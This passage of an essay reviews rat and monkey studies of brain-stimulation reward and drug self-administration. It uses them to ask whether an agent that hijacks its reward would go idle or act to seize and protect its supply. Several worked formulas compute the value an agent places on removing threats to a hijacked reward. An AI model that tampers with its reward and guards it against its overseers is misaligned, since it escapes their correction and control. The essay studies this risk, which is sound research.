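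Researchers could help settle this by giving each rat a lever that switches the constant current on or off and measuring how long the rat leaves it on. As of 2022, Pallikaras and Shizgal knew of only two studies of how continuous background stimulation of this tract affects self-stimulation, and in one of them the background current was off while the rats worked.

Until someone does such an experiment, we can conclude from Furlanetti's result only that if the current was rewarding, a free and constant supply of hijacked reward leaves a rat awake, curious and able to look after itself. That would be evidence against the idea that hijacked reward puts animals in a blissful stupor. The rats would also have had plenty of time for other things, but they had no way to influence the current and so no opportunity to protect it.

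### Rats that had to work for it

Rats are active when they have to work for brain stimulation. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that rats will run uphill and leap over hurdles to reach a lever that delivers strong stimulation. In his essay, Olds describes other experiments in which rats pressed one pedal up to 100 times to gain access to a second pedal that stimulated their brains.

Olds also measured how much pain a rat would accept. He used a box with a lever at each end and an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate its brain three times at one lever, but then it had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. Olds increased the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats working for brain stimulation tolerated far more painful shocks than rats that had gone without food for 24 hours and were running for food. In 1958 Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation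 was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as the hunger. In the later essay he wrote that the rats took four times as much shock.

Pain may be a misleading measure here. Olds notes in the abstract of his 1958 article that rewards tend to reduce sensitivity to pain, so a rat that had just stimulated its brain three times might have crossed the grid partly because its feet hurt less. The hurdles and the 100 presses don't have this problem, and they also show that rats will work hard for the current.

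Pallikaras and Shizgal describe an effect called priming, in which a few free bursts of brain stimulation before a trial make a rat pursue further stimulation more vigorously. In one experiment, thirsty rats could run down one arm of a maze for water or down the other for stimulation. They chose stimulation if they had just received free bursts, but water if the experimenters waited long enough after the bursts. A little hijacked reward made these rats want more, which is hard to reconcile with the Lebowski theorem's picture of an agent that hijacks its reward and is then content to do nothing. But the effect fades quickly, and rats' response to brief bursts may not predict how they would respond to an endless supply.

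Hijacked reward can come with some inactivity, depending on where the electrode is. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, rats pressed a lever up to 10,000 times an hour to stimulate the hypothalamus but only about 500 times an hour to stimulate brain areas linked to smell. Stimulating the areas linked to smell often reduced the rats' general activity.

Neglect is much better supported than stupor, and part of it comes from the work of earning the stimulation. Shizgal's laboratory trained rats to earn each burst of stimulation by holding down a lever for a set total time, then measured how each rat divided its time between holding the lever and everything else, including grooming, resting and exploring. The rats spent a smaller share of their time at the lever when the researchers raised the time required for each burst, and a larger share when they made the stimulation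 stronger.

A rat therefore neglects other activities most when the current is strong and takes a little work to get. Current that comes without work doesn't compete with eating or grooming, which may be why Furlanetti's rats looked after themselves so much better than rats at a lever, though their weaker current could also explain the difference. But the need to keep working can't explain all neglect. Olds's hungry rat missed its meal by staying still, and the thirsty rats in the maze could have reached water with a run as short as the one they made for the current.

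### The monkey that would not let go

The hurdle and grid experiments show that an animal will overcome an obstacle to reach its reward, but not whether it will defend a reward it already has. The most vivid evidence of that is a story Pallikaras and Shizgal heard from the researcher Eliot Gardner. Macaques that had used a handheld control to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle refused to give it up at the end of a session. The experimenter was not strong enough to pry the control from a monkey's grip and had to wait until the animal let go. Eventually, a mechanic at the air force base where the experiment took place set up a motor normally used to retract an aeroplane's landing gear and used it to pull the control away.

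Nobody published this as a result, and the story includes no counts and no comparison with how hard the same monkeys clung to a banana or an interesting toy. It also isn't clear whether the current was still on when the experimenter reached for the control. If it was, the monkeys may just have been continuing what they were doing, since letting go would have ended the reward at once.

Still, the story is evidence against the strongest version of the idle view, that an animal with hijacked reward doesn't care what happens to its supply. These monkeys resisted a threat when it arrived. If the story is accurate, the disanalogy argument's starting premise, that animals don't remove threats to a hijacked reward, needs qualifying.

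The macaques only held on to what was already in their hands, and the rats that crossed the grid got their reward within seconds. In these cases, the animals' effort was rewarded almost immediately. A monkey that hid the control between sessions, or attacked the experimenter at the door, would be stronger evidence for the seizure view.

Animals with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle mostly don't show stupor, so there is little of it to explain. The collapse of a rat that has pressed all day and the stupor of a heroin user are separate cases. Neglect does need explaining, because the demands of the lever account for only part of it. We also need to explain why neglect sometimes stays mild, and why no animal here took protective action against a threat before it arrived. The animals might not have foreseen a threat, or, like a rat in a bare cage, they might have had no way to do anything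 about it.

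## Do satiation and bodily needs explain why animals do no more?

A hijacked animal may never try to get more reward because it has already had enough. This explanation requires brain stimulation to satiate a rat the way food does, even though an electrode bypasses the stomach. If the explanation is right, we can learn little from rats about a machine that never has enough.

### How fullness lowers the value of food

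What an animal eats or drinks has different effects in its mouth and in its gut. Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1969 experiment by McFarland in which tasting water made thirsty animals work for it, while the total amount they took in determined when they stopped. The animals had learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland turned off the green key and offered a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some animals and sent the same amount straight into the stomach through a tube for others. The animals that could taste the water soon moved to the yellow key, pecked fast for a while and slowed down as their thirst went. The animals with the stomach tube showed no interest in it. When McFarland split the water between the mouth and the tube, the animals stopped after the same total amount, however it was divided.

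Food has a similar effect. The review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that when rats can press a lever to pump nutrients into their own stomachs, they don't press it at all in some studies, and in others they earn only about 30% of the calories they would normally eat. They do learn to press it if each dose comes with a taste of saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener.

Brain stimulation might reward an animal the way a taste does, but without ever making it full. *On the neural computation of utility* (Shizgal and Conover, 1996) describes a direct test in rats. Each rat had an electrode in its medial forebrain bundle and two tubes, one that squirted sugar solution into its mouth and one that could drain its stomach. The rat touched one spout to get sugar and another to get a short train of current pulses.

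With the drain open, the sugar flowed back out and the rat never got full. A hungry rat chose the sugar over a weak train of electrical pulses, but switched to the stimulation as the number of pulses rose. It turned down trains of 34 and 38 pulses that it would work for when there was no sugar. This suggests it compared both rewards on a single scale.

Shizgal and Conover then closed the drain, and the rats swallowed about 30 ml of sugar solution in half an hour, a very large meal for a rat. At the start, they preferred current with sugar to the same current alone. By the end, one rat had lost that preference and two others had reversed it, avoiding sugar that took no extra work to get. But the meal made almost no difference to how hard they worked for the current alone. Similarly, after a diuretic had drained sodium from their bodies, rats valued salty water more but did not value the current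 more.

Shizgal and Conover propose that the brain adjusts the value of sugar according to hunger, and the value of salt according to the need for sodium, before it converts both into a common measure of worth. The current acts after that point, so fullness can't reduce its value. If this is right, a large meal gives a rat no additional reason to stop pressing its lever.

### Rats that pressed for a day and a night

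In 1958, Olds tested whether rats get enough of the current itself. When he let rats press for an hour a day, they usually kept up the same rate throughout the hour, and from day to day for as many months as he tested them. One rat with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus pressed about 5,000 times an hour on each of 15 days.

He then gave rats continuous access to the lever for 48 hours. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed pressing at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, slowed down early. One rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

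Olds thought these forebrain rats showed genuine satiation. Tired muscles are unlikely to explain why they did no more, because the rat with the hypothalamic electrode pressed nearly fifty times as often in its first day. So a rat can have enough of a hijacked reward, depending on where the electrode is. Satiation is a good explanation for the septal rat, but not for the hypothalamic rats whose frantic pressing made self-stimulation famous, because they still wanted the current when they woke up.

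### Hunger and the position of the electrode

Olds also studied whether hunger changed how fast rats pressed for the current. He tested rats hungry one day and full the next, raising the current every eight minutes. Many pressed faster when hungry, but only over a narrow range of currents. One rat pressed 200% more when hungry at 10 microamperes and showed no difference at any other level. In another, the difference appeared only at 25 microamperes and above.

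Sex hormones affected pressing at some sites. A castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain, pressed well for 15 microamperes after testosterone injections. When its hormone level fell, it wouldn't press even for 55. Across 16 rats, hunger tended to reduce pressing at the sites where testosterone increased it, and testosterone tended to reduce pressing where hunger increased it. Olds concluded that the brain has partly separate reward systems for food and sex.

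The link with food is closest in the lateral hypothalamus. Margules and Olds (1962), in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, found that every rat that began eating when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate. Depriving the rats of food often greatly increased their self-stimulation. The overlap between feeding and reward is awkward for the theory that reward is relief from a need, because the rats worked to get the same current that made them eat as though they were hungry. Olds had suggested that neighbouring cells might produce hunger and reward, so that the same current reached both.

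If hunger increases pressing, a full stomach might reduce it. In his master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior*, Panksepp (1967) tried to fill rats' stomachs while they stimulated themselves. Every press delivered current to the lateral hypothalamus, and every fifth press also sent a squirt of water, milk or sugar solution through a tube into the stomach.

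Two of the four rats took breaks. One that had eaten freely beforehand first stopped after 9 ml of milk, and a hungry one after 22 ml. They moved to the far end of the box and crouched. A few free bursts of current brought them back to the lever, where they pressed as fast as before, though their next breaks came sooner.

The other two rats didn't stop. One took 51 ml of water without slowing down. The other was still pressing after 59 ml of sugar solution, which had increased its weight by 21% and stretched its belly tight. Panksepp ended the session to try to save the rat, but it was dead the next morning.

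The thesis used four rats and didn't check where the electrodes ended up, so it can't establish how common each result is. It also can't show whether the rats paused because their hunger was satisfied or because they were uncomfortable. Water eventually made them pause too, so a stretched stomach may be enough. But milk made them pause sooner than water did, which suggests that nutrients also matter.

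Satiation had clearer effects in other experiments. Panksepp cites one by Brady in which rats with certain septal electrodes stimulated themselves only when thirsty and stopped abruptly once they had drunk enough. In *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) found neurons near the lateral hypothalamus of monkeys that responded to food only when the animal was hungry. Self-stimulation in the same region weakened when the monkeys were full. Shizgal and Conover's result therefore doesn't hold at every electrode site. Satiation can restrain self-stimulation at some sites, but at others a rat will continue until its stomach is dangerously swollen.

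### Making food behave like brain stimulation

Panksepp then tried the opposite approach, fitting rats with tubes that squirted chocolate milk into their mouths as soon as they pressed. Rats learn to press for current unusually fast, often give up quickly when it stops, and may need a free burst before they start again. He suspected that some of this came from how the reward arrives, since current comes at the moment of the press while food has to be found and eaten.

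Hungry rats with these tubes learned to press in 1 to 3.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 35 minutes for rats that had to get the milk from a dipper. When Panksepp turned off the milk, the rats with tubes didn't give up any sooner than the rats with the dipper. He then tested rats that had tubes but could eat freely between sessions. They pressed an average of 56 times in the 15 minutes after the milk stopped, while hungry ones pressed 149 times. When he later gave the well-fed rats two free squirts of milk, five out of seven went back to the lever within a minute. The rats working for milk also bit the lever and darted about, as self-stimulating rats do.

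In these experiments, rats working for current most closely resembled well-fed rats working for a treat. This similarity would help explain why a rat does so little when its current fails. Olds's first rat soon went to sleep, whereas a hungry rat without food would have had a reason to keep trying. Lacking a bodily need for the reward may therefore make an animal more passive.

### Rats that starved beside a food lever

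Hunger, another possible limit, does not always pull a hijacked animal away from the lever. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let rats stimulate their brains during their daily feeding session. Depending on where the electrode was, some rats pressed for current instead of food and in effect starved themselves. G. Spies reported the same year that rats with electrodes in the feeding area of the lateral hypothalamus chose current over food even after long food deprivation, while rats with electrodes elsewhere did not.

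Spies thought the current might imitate the brain's signal that food had arrived, making a starving rat feel full. If so, the rat wasn't ignoring its hunger. Rossi and Stutz tested this with both food and water in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (1978).

Rossi and Stutz used 16 rats that reliably pressed a lever for brain stimulation. They first deprived the rats of water for 23.5 hours a day and let them press a lever for it during the remaining half hour. Then, for four days, a lever on the opposite wall delivered current to the brain during that half hour, and a tape recorder stored the timing of every burst. After the rats had gone back to drinking normally, Rossi and Stutz turned off the current lever. While each rat could press for water, they stimulated its brain with the timing recorded from its own earlier sessions, regardless of what it did. Two weeks later, they repeated the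 procedure with food.

When both levers worked, eight of the rats almost completely neglected both water and food, while the other eight kept eating and drinking. Of the eight that neglected them, seven had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle and one had an electrode nearby. None of the other rats had electrodes in the bundle. The rats that neglected food and water had also pressed faster for current than the others before both levers worked at once.

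If the current had made the rats feel full, playing back the recordings should also have made them neglect food and water. But when the rats received the current without having to press for it, neither group pressed significantly less for food or water. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the rats had neglected both because they preferred the current. One objection is that current may be less rewarding when an animal doesn't control it, as Ellman and colleagues' escape experiments suggest. But Spies's explanation requires only that the current reach the cells that signal a meal, which it should do whether or not the animal controls it.

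Stimulating other brain sites may still cause a false feeling of fullness. Sadowski reports that self-stimulation in some forebrain areas put dogs off attractive food, apparently because it briefly made them feel full.

Furlanetti and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They point out that the early experiments used complicated feeding schedules, and that later ones produced similar starvation with other sources of novelty and stress. In the experiments they cite, rats had running wheels and could eat only during a short period. So a rat can starve itself without an electrode, and the short feeding period probably causes some of the harm.

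But novelty doesn't explain Rossi and Stutz's results well. Their rats already knew the box and the current before they had to choose, and the eight that kept eating were on the same schedule as the eight that didn't. The short feeding period forced all the rats to choose between food and current, but something about the current made half of them choose it over food.

These rats were hungry or thirsty, but they stayed where they were even though food or water was at the other end of a box only 30 centimetres long. So at the strongest sites, bodily needs didn't interrupt the hijacked reward. Those needs could still limit what a rat achieves, because a rat that neglects food for long enough will weaken and die, but this is different from the rat being content to do nothing.

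### A reward with a ceiling

Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which reward is the fall in drive, shows how the reward from a real need differs from the reward a rat gets at its lever. Adding up the rewards for $n$ events gives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\left[D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})\right]=D(H_0)-D(H_n)\le D(H_0)$$

The drive after one event is also the drive before the next, so every drive in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, so the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. Drive is a distance and can't fall below zero, so the total reward can't exceed the starting drive.

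Suppose a rat begins 8 units short of food. It eats 5 units and gets a reward of 5. It then runs until it is 7 units short, which raises its drive from 3 to 7 and gives it a reward of −4. It then eats 7 units and gets a reward of 7. The total is $5-4+7=8$, which equals the drive it started with, and further eating cannot increase it.

The ceiling exists only because growing hungry counts as a negative reward. If a designer rewarded relief but ignored growing hunger, the same rat would collect a reward of 12, and it could keep adding to that without limit by repeatedly getting hungry and eating. So a need that can be satisfied doesn't by itself limit how much reward an agent can collect.

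With a discount factor below 1, timing matters too. Each drive in the middle no longer cancels completely, because the plus sign comes one step later and so counts for slightly less. Keramati and Gutkin show that the return becomes:

$$G_0=D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\left[D(H_1)+\gamma D(H_2)+\gamma^2D(H_3)+\dots\right]$$

The return still can't exceed the starting drive, but the agent now does best by keeping its drive low, especially in the near future. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk across a hill between two fixed points. The route makes no difference to the total if every climb cancels an equal descent, but if nearby heights count for more, the best route goes straight down and stays at the bottom for as long as possible. Researchers have since trained artificial agents on this kind of reward, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

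Brain stimulation doesn't fit this formula. A burst of current puts no food or water into the body, so the drive stays the same and the predicted reward is zero. Keramati and Gutkin faced a similar problem with very rich foods, which animals go on eating after they have met their needs. They added a term $T$ for reward that doesn't depend on need:

$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)+T$$

Here $K_t$ is the amount by which the food changes the body. If drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and each mouthful provides the same amount $K$, the extra term has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$. With $T=4$ and $K=1$, an animal eats 2 units past the set point and stops. If each mouthful provides only a tenth as much, it eats 20 units past the set point.

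For an electrode, $K$ is zero, so stimulation never sates the animal. After $n$ bursts its total reward is $D(H_0)-D(H_n)+nT$, and $nT$ grows without limit. This describes Olds's hypothalamic rats well, but to fit his septal rats, $T$ would have to shrink with use.

The same formula suggests when hunger should make an animal leave its lever. With a squared drive, one unit of food is worth 7 to an animal that is 4 units short (16 − 9) and 15 to one that is 8 units short (64 − 49). If the current the animal could get in the same time is worth 10, it will stay at the lever at first and leave to eat as it gets hungrier. But if hunger also doubles the value of the current, to 20, the animal will stay even when it is 8 units short. Since hunger often increases pressing for stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, this could partly explain why rats stimulated there starved. Rossi and Stutz's simpler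 explanation is that the current was worth more than any meal.

### Needs that grow back

An animal with a ceiling on its reward still has reason to protect its food supply, even when it has nothing to gain from more food now. Suppose an agent is full, so its drive is zero. If its food supply is perfectly safe, it can stay full forever, and its return is zero. If the supply disappears and hunger grows by one unit per step, it gets a reward of −1 at every step, and its return is $-1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is −100.

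Now suppose the supply has a 1% risk of vanishing for good at each step. The full agent's expected return $V$ satisfies

$$V=0.01\times(-100)+0.99\times0.99\,V$$

which gives $V\approx-50$. Removing the risk would therefore be worth about 50. That is almost exactly what it was worth to the earlier agent with a hijacked reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, removing the risk is worth only about 0.04 to the full agent, so it has little reason to bother.

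These figures assume that hunger keeps growing indefinitely. If the agent starved to death after 20 steps and its negative rewards ended there, the penalty for losing the supply would be about 18 instead of 100. That penalty would still give the agent a reason to protect its food so that it can eat again, even though satiation removes its motive to get a bigger meal.

An agent whose needs keep returning might store food, guard a water hole or drive off rivals, which would seem to fit the seizure view better than the idle view. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learn to act before a need arises, and the two researchers predict that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth after a signal that cold was coming. Many animals hoard food, though they may not foresee the shortage that makes the hoard useful.

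As Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge, the formula covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, and a rat's body doesn't regulate electrical stimulation of the brain. Hunger gives an animal a stronger reason to look for food the longer it goes without, but a rat's desire for stimulation may fade while it is away from the lever. Panksepp notes that rats running a maze for stimulation were slower on the first run of a day than on the last run of the day before, whereas rats running for food had improved by the next day. The desire doesn't disappear completely, since in Olds's maze the first run of the day still got faster from one day to the next.

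## Do fatigue and tolerance make hijacked animals stop?

A rat that is never sated by brain stimulation might still stop pressing the lever because it is exhausted, or because the current no longer has much effect on it. Someone who observed only the lever presses could mistake either for satiety.

### Rats that pressed until they slept

Olds found that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for as long as their bodies allowed. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, so it must have pressed over 50,000 times before it slept. It couldn't keep the current on by resting a foot on the pedal, because the current went off after half a second and the rat had to let go and press again. Olds says that rats with these electrodes typically pressed for a day, slept, and then resumed pressing at the same rate.

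Fatigue stops a hijacked animal only until it recovers, and it sets in too late to explain most of the neglect of food and water. Rossi and Stutz's rats ignored both in half-hour sessions, which were too short for the rats to wear themselves out.

Falling asleep after brain stimulation doesn't always mean a rat is exhausted. The first rat in Olds's Skinner box had pressed only about 360 times when he turned off the current, and it soon went to sleep. It probably slept because pressing no longer delivered a shock. According to Olds's 1956 account, one free shock was enough to start it pressing again once the current was back on. An earlier rat, which kept returning to a corner of its box, wandered off after several shocks on the first day and slept somewhere else. The next day it seemed keener on the corner than before.

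Pressing rates alone can't settle such cases. Hernandez, Breton and colleagues (2010) point out in *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit* that a rat may press less because it is less able to press or because the current is less rewarding. Shizgal's laboratory varied both the strength of the current and the work required, which helps to tell these explanations apart.

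### Resting without being tired

Rats also take short breaks while they work for current, and they might do so even if they never tired. In *Some Work and Some Play*, Niyogi, Shizgal and Dayan (2014) model a rat that holds down a lever for a set time, receives a burst of current and then chooses how long to rest, groom or explore before it starts again. They call these activities leisure and assume that the rat enjoys them for their own sake.

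Let $P$ be the time the rat must hold the lever, $R$ the value of the burst, $\tau$ the length of the break and $C(\tau)$ the value of a break that long. If the rat always takes breaks of the same length, its average reward per second is:

$$\rho = \frac{R + C(\tau)}{P + \tau}$$

During a break, the rat gives up the reward it could have earned in that time. The net value of a break is therefore $C(\tau) - \rho\tau$, where $\rho$ is the rat's average reward per second. The rat should keep resting until another second of rest is worth less than $\rho$.

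Suppose the rat must hold the lever for 10 seconds and a break is worth $10\ln(1+\tau)$, so that each further second of rest adds less than the one before. If a burst is worth 10, the best break lasts about 4.4 seconds, and the rat works 70% of the time. If a burst is worth 50, the best break lasts 0.9 seconds. If it is worth 100 or more, the rat does best to take no breaks. Niyogi and colleagues deliberately left out fatigue and satiation, so these results don't depend on tired muscles.

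Real rats don't always pick the best option, so the model also allows for some randomness:

$$p(\tau) \propto e^{\beta\,[C(\tau) - \rho\tau]}$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of a break of length $\tau$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the rat chooses better break lengths. Every length is equally likely when $\beta$ is zero, and the rat nearly always takes the best break when $\beta$ is very large. With some randomness and a high payoff, the rat takes mostly very short breaks and works almost continuously.

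The timing of real rats' breaks fits this account. At moderate payoffs, rats take almost all their breaks just after a burst, then hold the lever continuously until the next. If tired muscles forced the breaks, more of them should come partway through the work. A fuller version of the model, in *Optimal indolence* (Niyogi, Breton and colleagues, 2014), lets the simulated rat stop partway.

The model could also help distinguish leisure from fatigue. If each further second of rest is worth less than the last, a rat that must work much longer for each burst may spend a larger share of its time working. In the example above, raising the required time from 10 to 30 seconds raises the share from 70% to about 74%, because the breaks lengthen proportionally less than the work. A rat that was getting tired should instead need to rest for a larger share of its time.

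The model also shows how much the need to earn each burst could add to a rat's passivity. When a burst is worth 100 units of reward, the rat loses 10 units for every second it spends away, or 600 for a minute. Anything it could do in that minute to protect its supply would have to be worth more than 600 units.

But under the model, a rat receiving a very strong current would never stop. Olds's rat did stop after 26 hours, when it collapsed because of fatigue or the need for sleep.

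### Does brain stimulation wear off?

Olds's rats pressed at the same rate for months, but they could still have developed some tolerance. A current far stronger than necessary might lose half its effect before a rat slowed down. Tracking the weakest current that still makes a rat press would give better evidence, because tolerance should raise that threshold.

Olds measured how fast a rat pressed for different levels of current from an electrode near the diagonal band, a bundle of fibres at the base of the forebrain. The rat reached its full pressing rate at 10 microamperes and pressed no faster at any level up to 150. Its pressing rate at each level stayed the same every day for eight months. If the current had been losing its effect, the rat should eventually have needed more than 10 microamperes to reach its full rate.

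Researchers can also look for tolerance by letting a rat choose its own current. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers, both of which stimulated the brain. Each press on one lever raised the current slightly for the next burst, and each press on the other lowered it. Five-minute periods with stimulation alternated with five-minute periods without it. Two rats, one tested for six hours and the other for four, switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within fairly narrow limits. Growing tolerance should have made them keep raising the current, but neither rat did so.

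This stability makes self-stimulation useful for other research. *Encore* (Petković and Chaudhury, 2022), a review of animal models of depression, lists it as a reliable test, stable over time, for the loss of pleasure. If the current lost its effect by itself, researchers could not easily tell whether stress had made a rat less responsive to reward.

Yampolskiy claims that direct brain stimulation produces no tolerance. This looks roughly right for rats that press for short bursts of stimulation, but it may not hold for constant current. The activity of Furlanetti's rats fell sharply after the first day of constant current, although they may have been getting used to a side effect rather than a reward.

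### How a pleasure creates its opposite

With drugs, tolerance is easy to find. *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) explains it by proposing that the brain automatically opposes strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant. A stimulus produces a first reaction, and the brain responds with a second, opposing one. The animal's feeling is the difference between the two. When the stimulus ends, the first reaction stops at once but the second lingers, so the animal briefly feels the opposite of what it felt before. Repetition strengthens the second reaction and disuse weakens it.

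They illustrate this with dogs that received ten-second electric shocks. During the first few shocks, a dog's heart might speed up by 150 beats a minute. When the shock ended, its heart rate often fell 20 to 30 beats below normal and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions, the shock hardly raised the heart rate at all, but the drop afterwards was sometimes more than 50 beats and could last five minutes. At first the dogs crept about warily after a session, but later they ran around, jumping up on people and wagging their tails.

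A new opiate user feels intense pleasure, then craving and painful, frightening withdrawal. After weeks of use, a dose only makes the user feel normal, and withdrawal is worse and can last for months.

Suppose the drug's direct effect always adds 10 to how good a user feels, and the opposing reaction subtracts 4 in a new user and 9 in a habitual one. The new user feels 6 on the drug and −4 as it wears off. The habitual user feels only 1 on the drug and −9 without it. A dose taken during the bad period improves either user's state by 10, so the habitual user gains as much from it as the new user does, even though it brings him almost no pleasure. He also has more to fear from running out, because his bad period is worse and lasts longer.

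Solomon and Corbit argue that a lasting addiction requires the bad period after a reward to be long and very unpleasant. A dog that gets a single M&M stares tensely at the experimenter's hand, but if no more sweets come, its craving fades within 15 to 30 seconds, so it doesn't need another sweet to end the craving.

A rat pressing a lever for stimulation seems closer to this dog than to a heroin user. When the current fails, the rat presses a few more times and gives up, but a free burst makes it eager again. If the theory is right, the craving left by brief stimulation fades too soon to send the rat looking for more. This may partly explain why a rat goes to sleep when its lever stops working, while an addict without heroin goes out to find some.

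The theory has more trouble explaining the rat that needed the same current for eight months, because repetition should have strengthened the opposing reaction. Perhaps half a second of current is too short to provoke much of a reaction. In *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, a later version of the theory, Solomon (1980) writes that tolerance and withdrawal often follow frequent repetition, which leaves room for exceptions.

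### Rats with more cocaine

Rats that can take cocaine for only a short time each day tend to limit their intake. If each injection contains more of the drug, they take fewer, so the total stays about the same. Ahmed and Koob (1999), in *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation*, tested whether longer access would change that total.

Ahmed and Koob trained two groups of rats to take cocaine for an hour a day, at 250 micrograms per injection. They then gave one group six hours a day and kept the other at one. The six-hour rats eventually took nearly twice as much cocaine as the others, whatever the size of the injection. When the researchers cut their access back to an hour a day, their intake fell very slowly and was still high two months later.

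Ordinary tolerance could produce this result, but so could a rise in the total drug effect the rat aims for. Suppose a rat takes cocaine until the total effect reaches 12. If each injection adds 2, the rat will take six. If tolerance halves the effect of each injection, the rat will take twelve. It will also take twelve if each injection still adds 2 but the rat now aims for 24. Ahmed and Koob favour the second explanation and think the rise is lasting. Under either explanation, rats given more access to the drug came to want more of it. *Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) suggests that lasting changes in the brain's reward system drive this kind of excessive intake.

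Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise removed the time limit. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, they put tubes into the jugular veins of 23 rats at Concordia University in Montreal and let one group inject itself with cocaine and the other with heroin. Within a month, 90% of the cocaine rats had died, compared with 36% of the heroin rats. The cocaine rats tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight. The surviving heroin rats went on grooming, kept their weight and stayed in generally good health.

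So a rat can hijack its reward with a drug and still look after itself. The cocaine rats look much more like animals that died of self-neglect, but cocaine is also poisonous, so we can't infer from their deaths how much they wanted it. The restraint they showed in short sessions evidently didn't protect them when the supply was continuous.

Rats that can take heroin for 23 hours a day, with food and water also available, increase their daily intake over about two weeks. Tolerance doesn't seem to make them lose interest in the drug.

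### Does a weaker reward mean more effort or less?

Researchers can imitate tolerance by giving an animal a second drug that partly blocks the first. In *Heroin and cocaine intravenous self-administration in rats* (1982), rats pressed a lever for heroin or cocaine in daily three-hour sessions. Naltrexone, which blocks the receptors heroin acts on, made rats take more heroin, especially at larger doses, but did not change how much cocaine they took. A low dose of flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine, made rats take more cocaine but not more heroin. A high dose made them stop pressing for cocaine.

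As a drug reward weakens, an animal therefore pursues it more, until the reward is so weak that the animal gives up. Tolerance would make the animal busier at first, and idle only if the tolerance became very strong.

With brain stimulation, by contrast, Hernandez and colleagues' rats spent less of their time working when the current was weaker, as the leisure model predicts. In the example above, when the value of a burst falls from 50 to 10, the best break lengthens from 0.9 to 4.4 seconds. If rats did develop tolerance to the current, they would probably spend less time at the lever.

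The difference may come from how the rewards add up. A rat that takes two injections of cocaine close together has more of the drug in its blood, so it can make up for weak doses by taking more of them. A burst of current is over almost at once. Hernandez and colleagues note that rats seem to judge a burst by its peak, and that lengthening it beyond a certain point adds nothing to its value. Two weak bursts therefore can't replace a strong one.

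An agent that tries to maximize its total reward, as a reinforcement learner does, might respond to a weaker signal by collecting more of it if it could. But this only gives it a reason to consume more. The rats that doubled their cocaine intake used the lever they already had. A human user with growing tolerance also has to find more money for the drug.

### Stupor as an effect of the drug

A drug can make an animal stop moving without satisfying it. Opioids, for example, sedate people as well as rewarding them, which may explain the motionless heroin user, probably the most familiar picture of hijacked reward leading to idleness.

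In *Self-administration of heroin, acetylmethadol, morphine, and methadone in rhesus monkeys*, Harrigan and Downs (1978) found that monkeys would inject themselves with all four opioids. They took more of the drug per day when each injection was larger. At high doses of methadone and acetylmethadol, some monkeys had trouble breathing or fell into a stupor, which would keep a monkey from pressing for another dose even if it wanted one. Naloxone, an antidote for opioid overdose, partly or completely reversed these effects.

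The antidote's effect shows that the stupor came from the drug's action on opioid receptors. But it doesn't show whether sedation or reward caused the stupor, because the antidote blocks the receptors responsible for both.

Olds used a better method to test a different drug, the tranquilliser chlorpromazine, by comparing its effects on rats with electrodes at different sites. One rat with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus stopped pressing altogether, at every current he tried. Another, with its electrode in the middle of the hypothalamus, pressed at most a quarter less. If the drug had made rats too drowsy to move, both should have stopped. Olds concluded that it had weakened the reward at some sites and left the ability to press intact. To show that an opioid had sedated a rat, we would want to see it slow everything the animal did, whatever the reward.

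The timing of heroin's effects hints that its pleasure and its stupor have partly different causes. *Heroin and its metabolites* (Milella, D'Ottavio and colleagues, 2023) describes an almost instant rush of ecstatic pleasure that lasts about a minute, then a stunned calm, then several hours of contentment. The body quickly turns heroin into other active compounds, including morphine. For the first eight minutes after an injection, the blood contains more heroin than any of these compounds, while morphine stays in the blood for hours. Milella and colleagues propose that different compounds produce the successive stages. Their description of the stages relies on the experience of users and specialists, because few studies have measured them. The calm is also pleasant, so it may be part of the reward as well as sedation.

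Cocaine is intensely rewarding and makes animals more active, and rats that can stimulate their own hypothalamus press a lever thousands of times an hour. If hijacked reward itself caused stupor, these animals should be in a stupor too. The heroin user's stupor is therefore poor evidence that a machine would go idle, since a high reward signal would not in itself sedate the machine.

Fatigue and tolerance do little to support the claim that biological limits keep hijacked animals passive. Fatigue explains why a rat collapses after a day of pressing a lever, and tolerance helps explain why drug users need increasing doses. But when Olds's rat woke up, it was rested and the current still worked as well as before, and the rat only went back to pressing the lever.

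## Do animals fail to protect a hijacked reward because they cannot plan far ahead?

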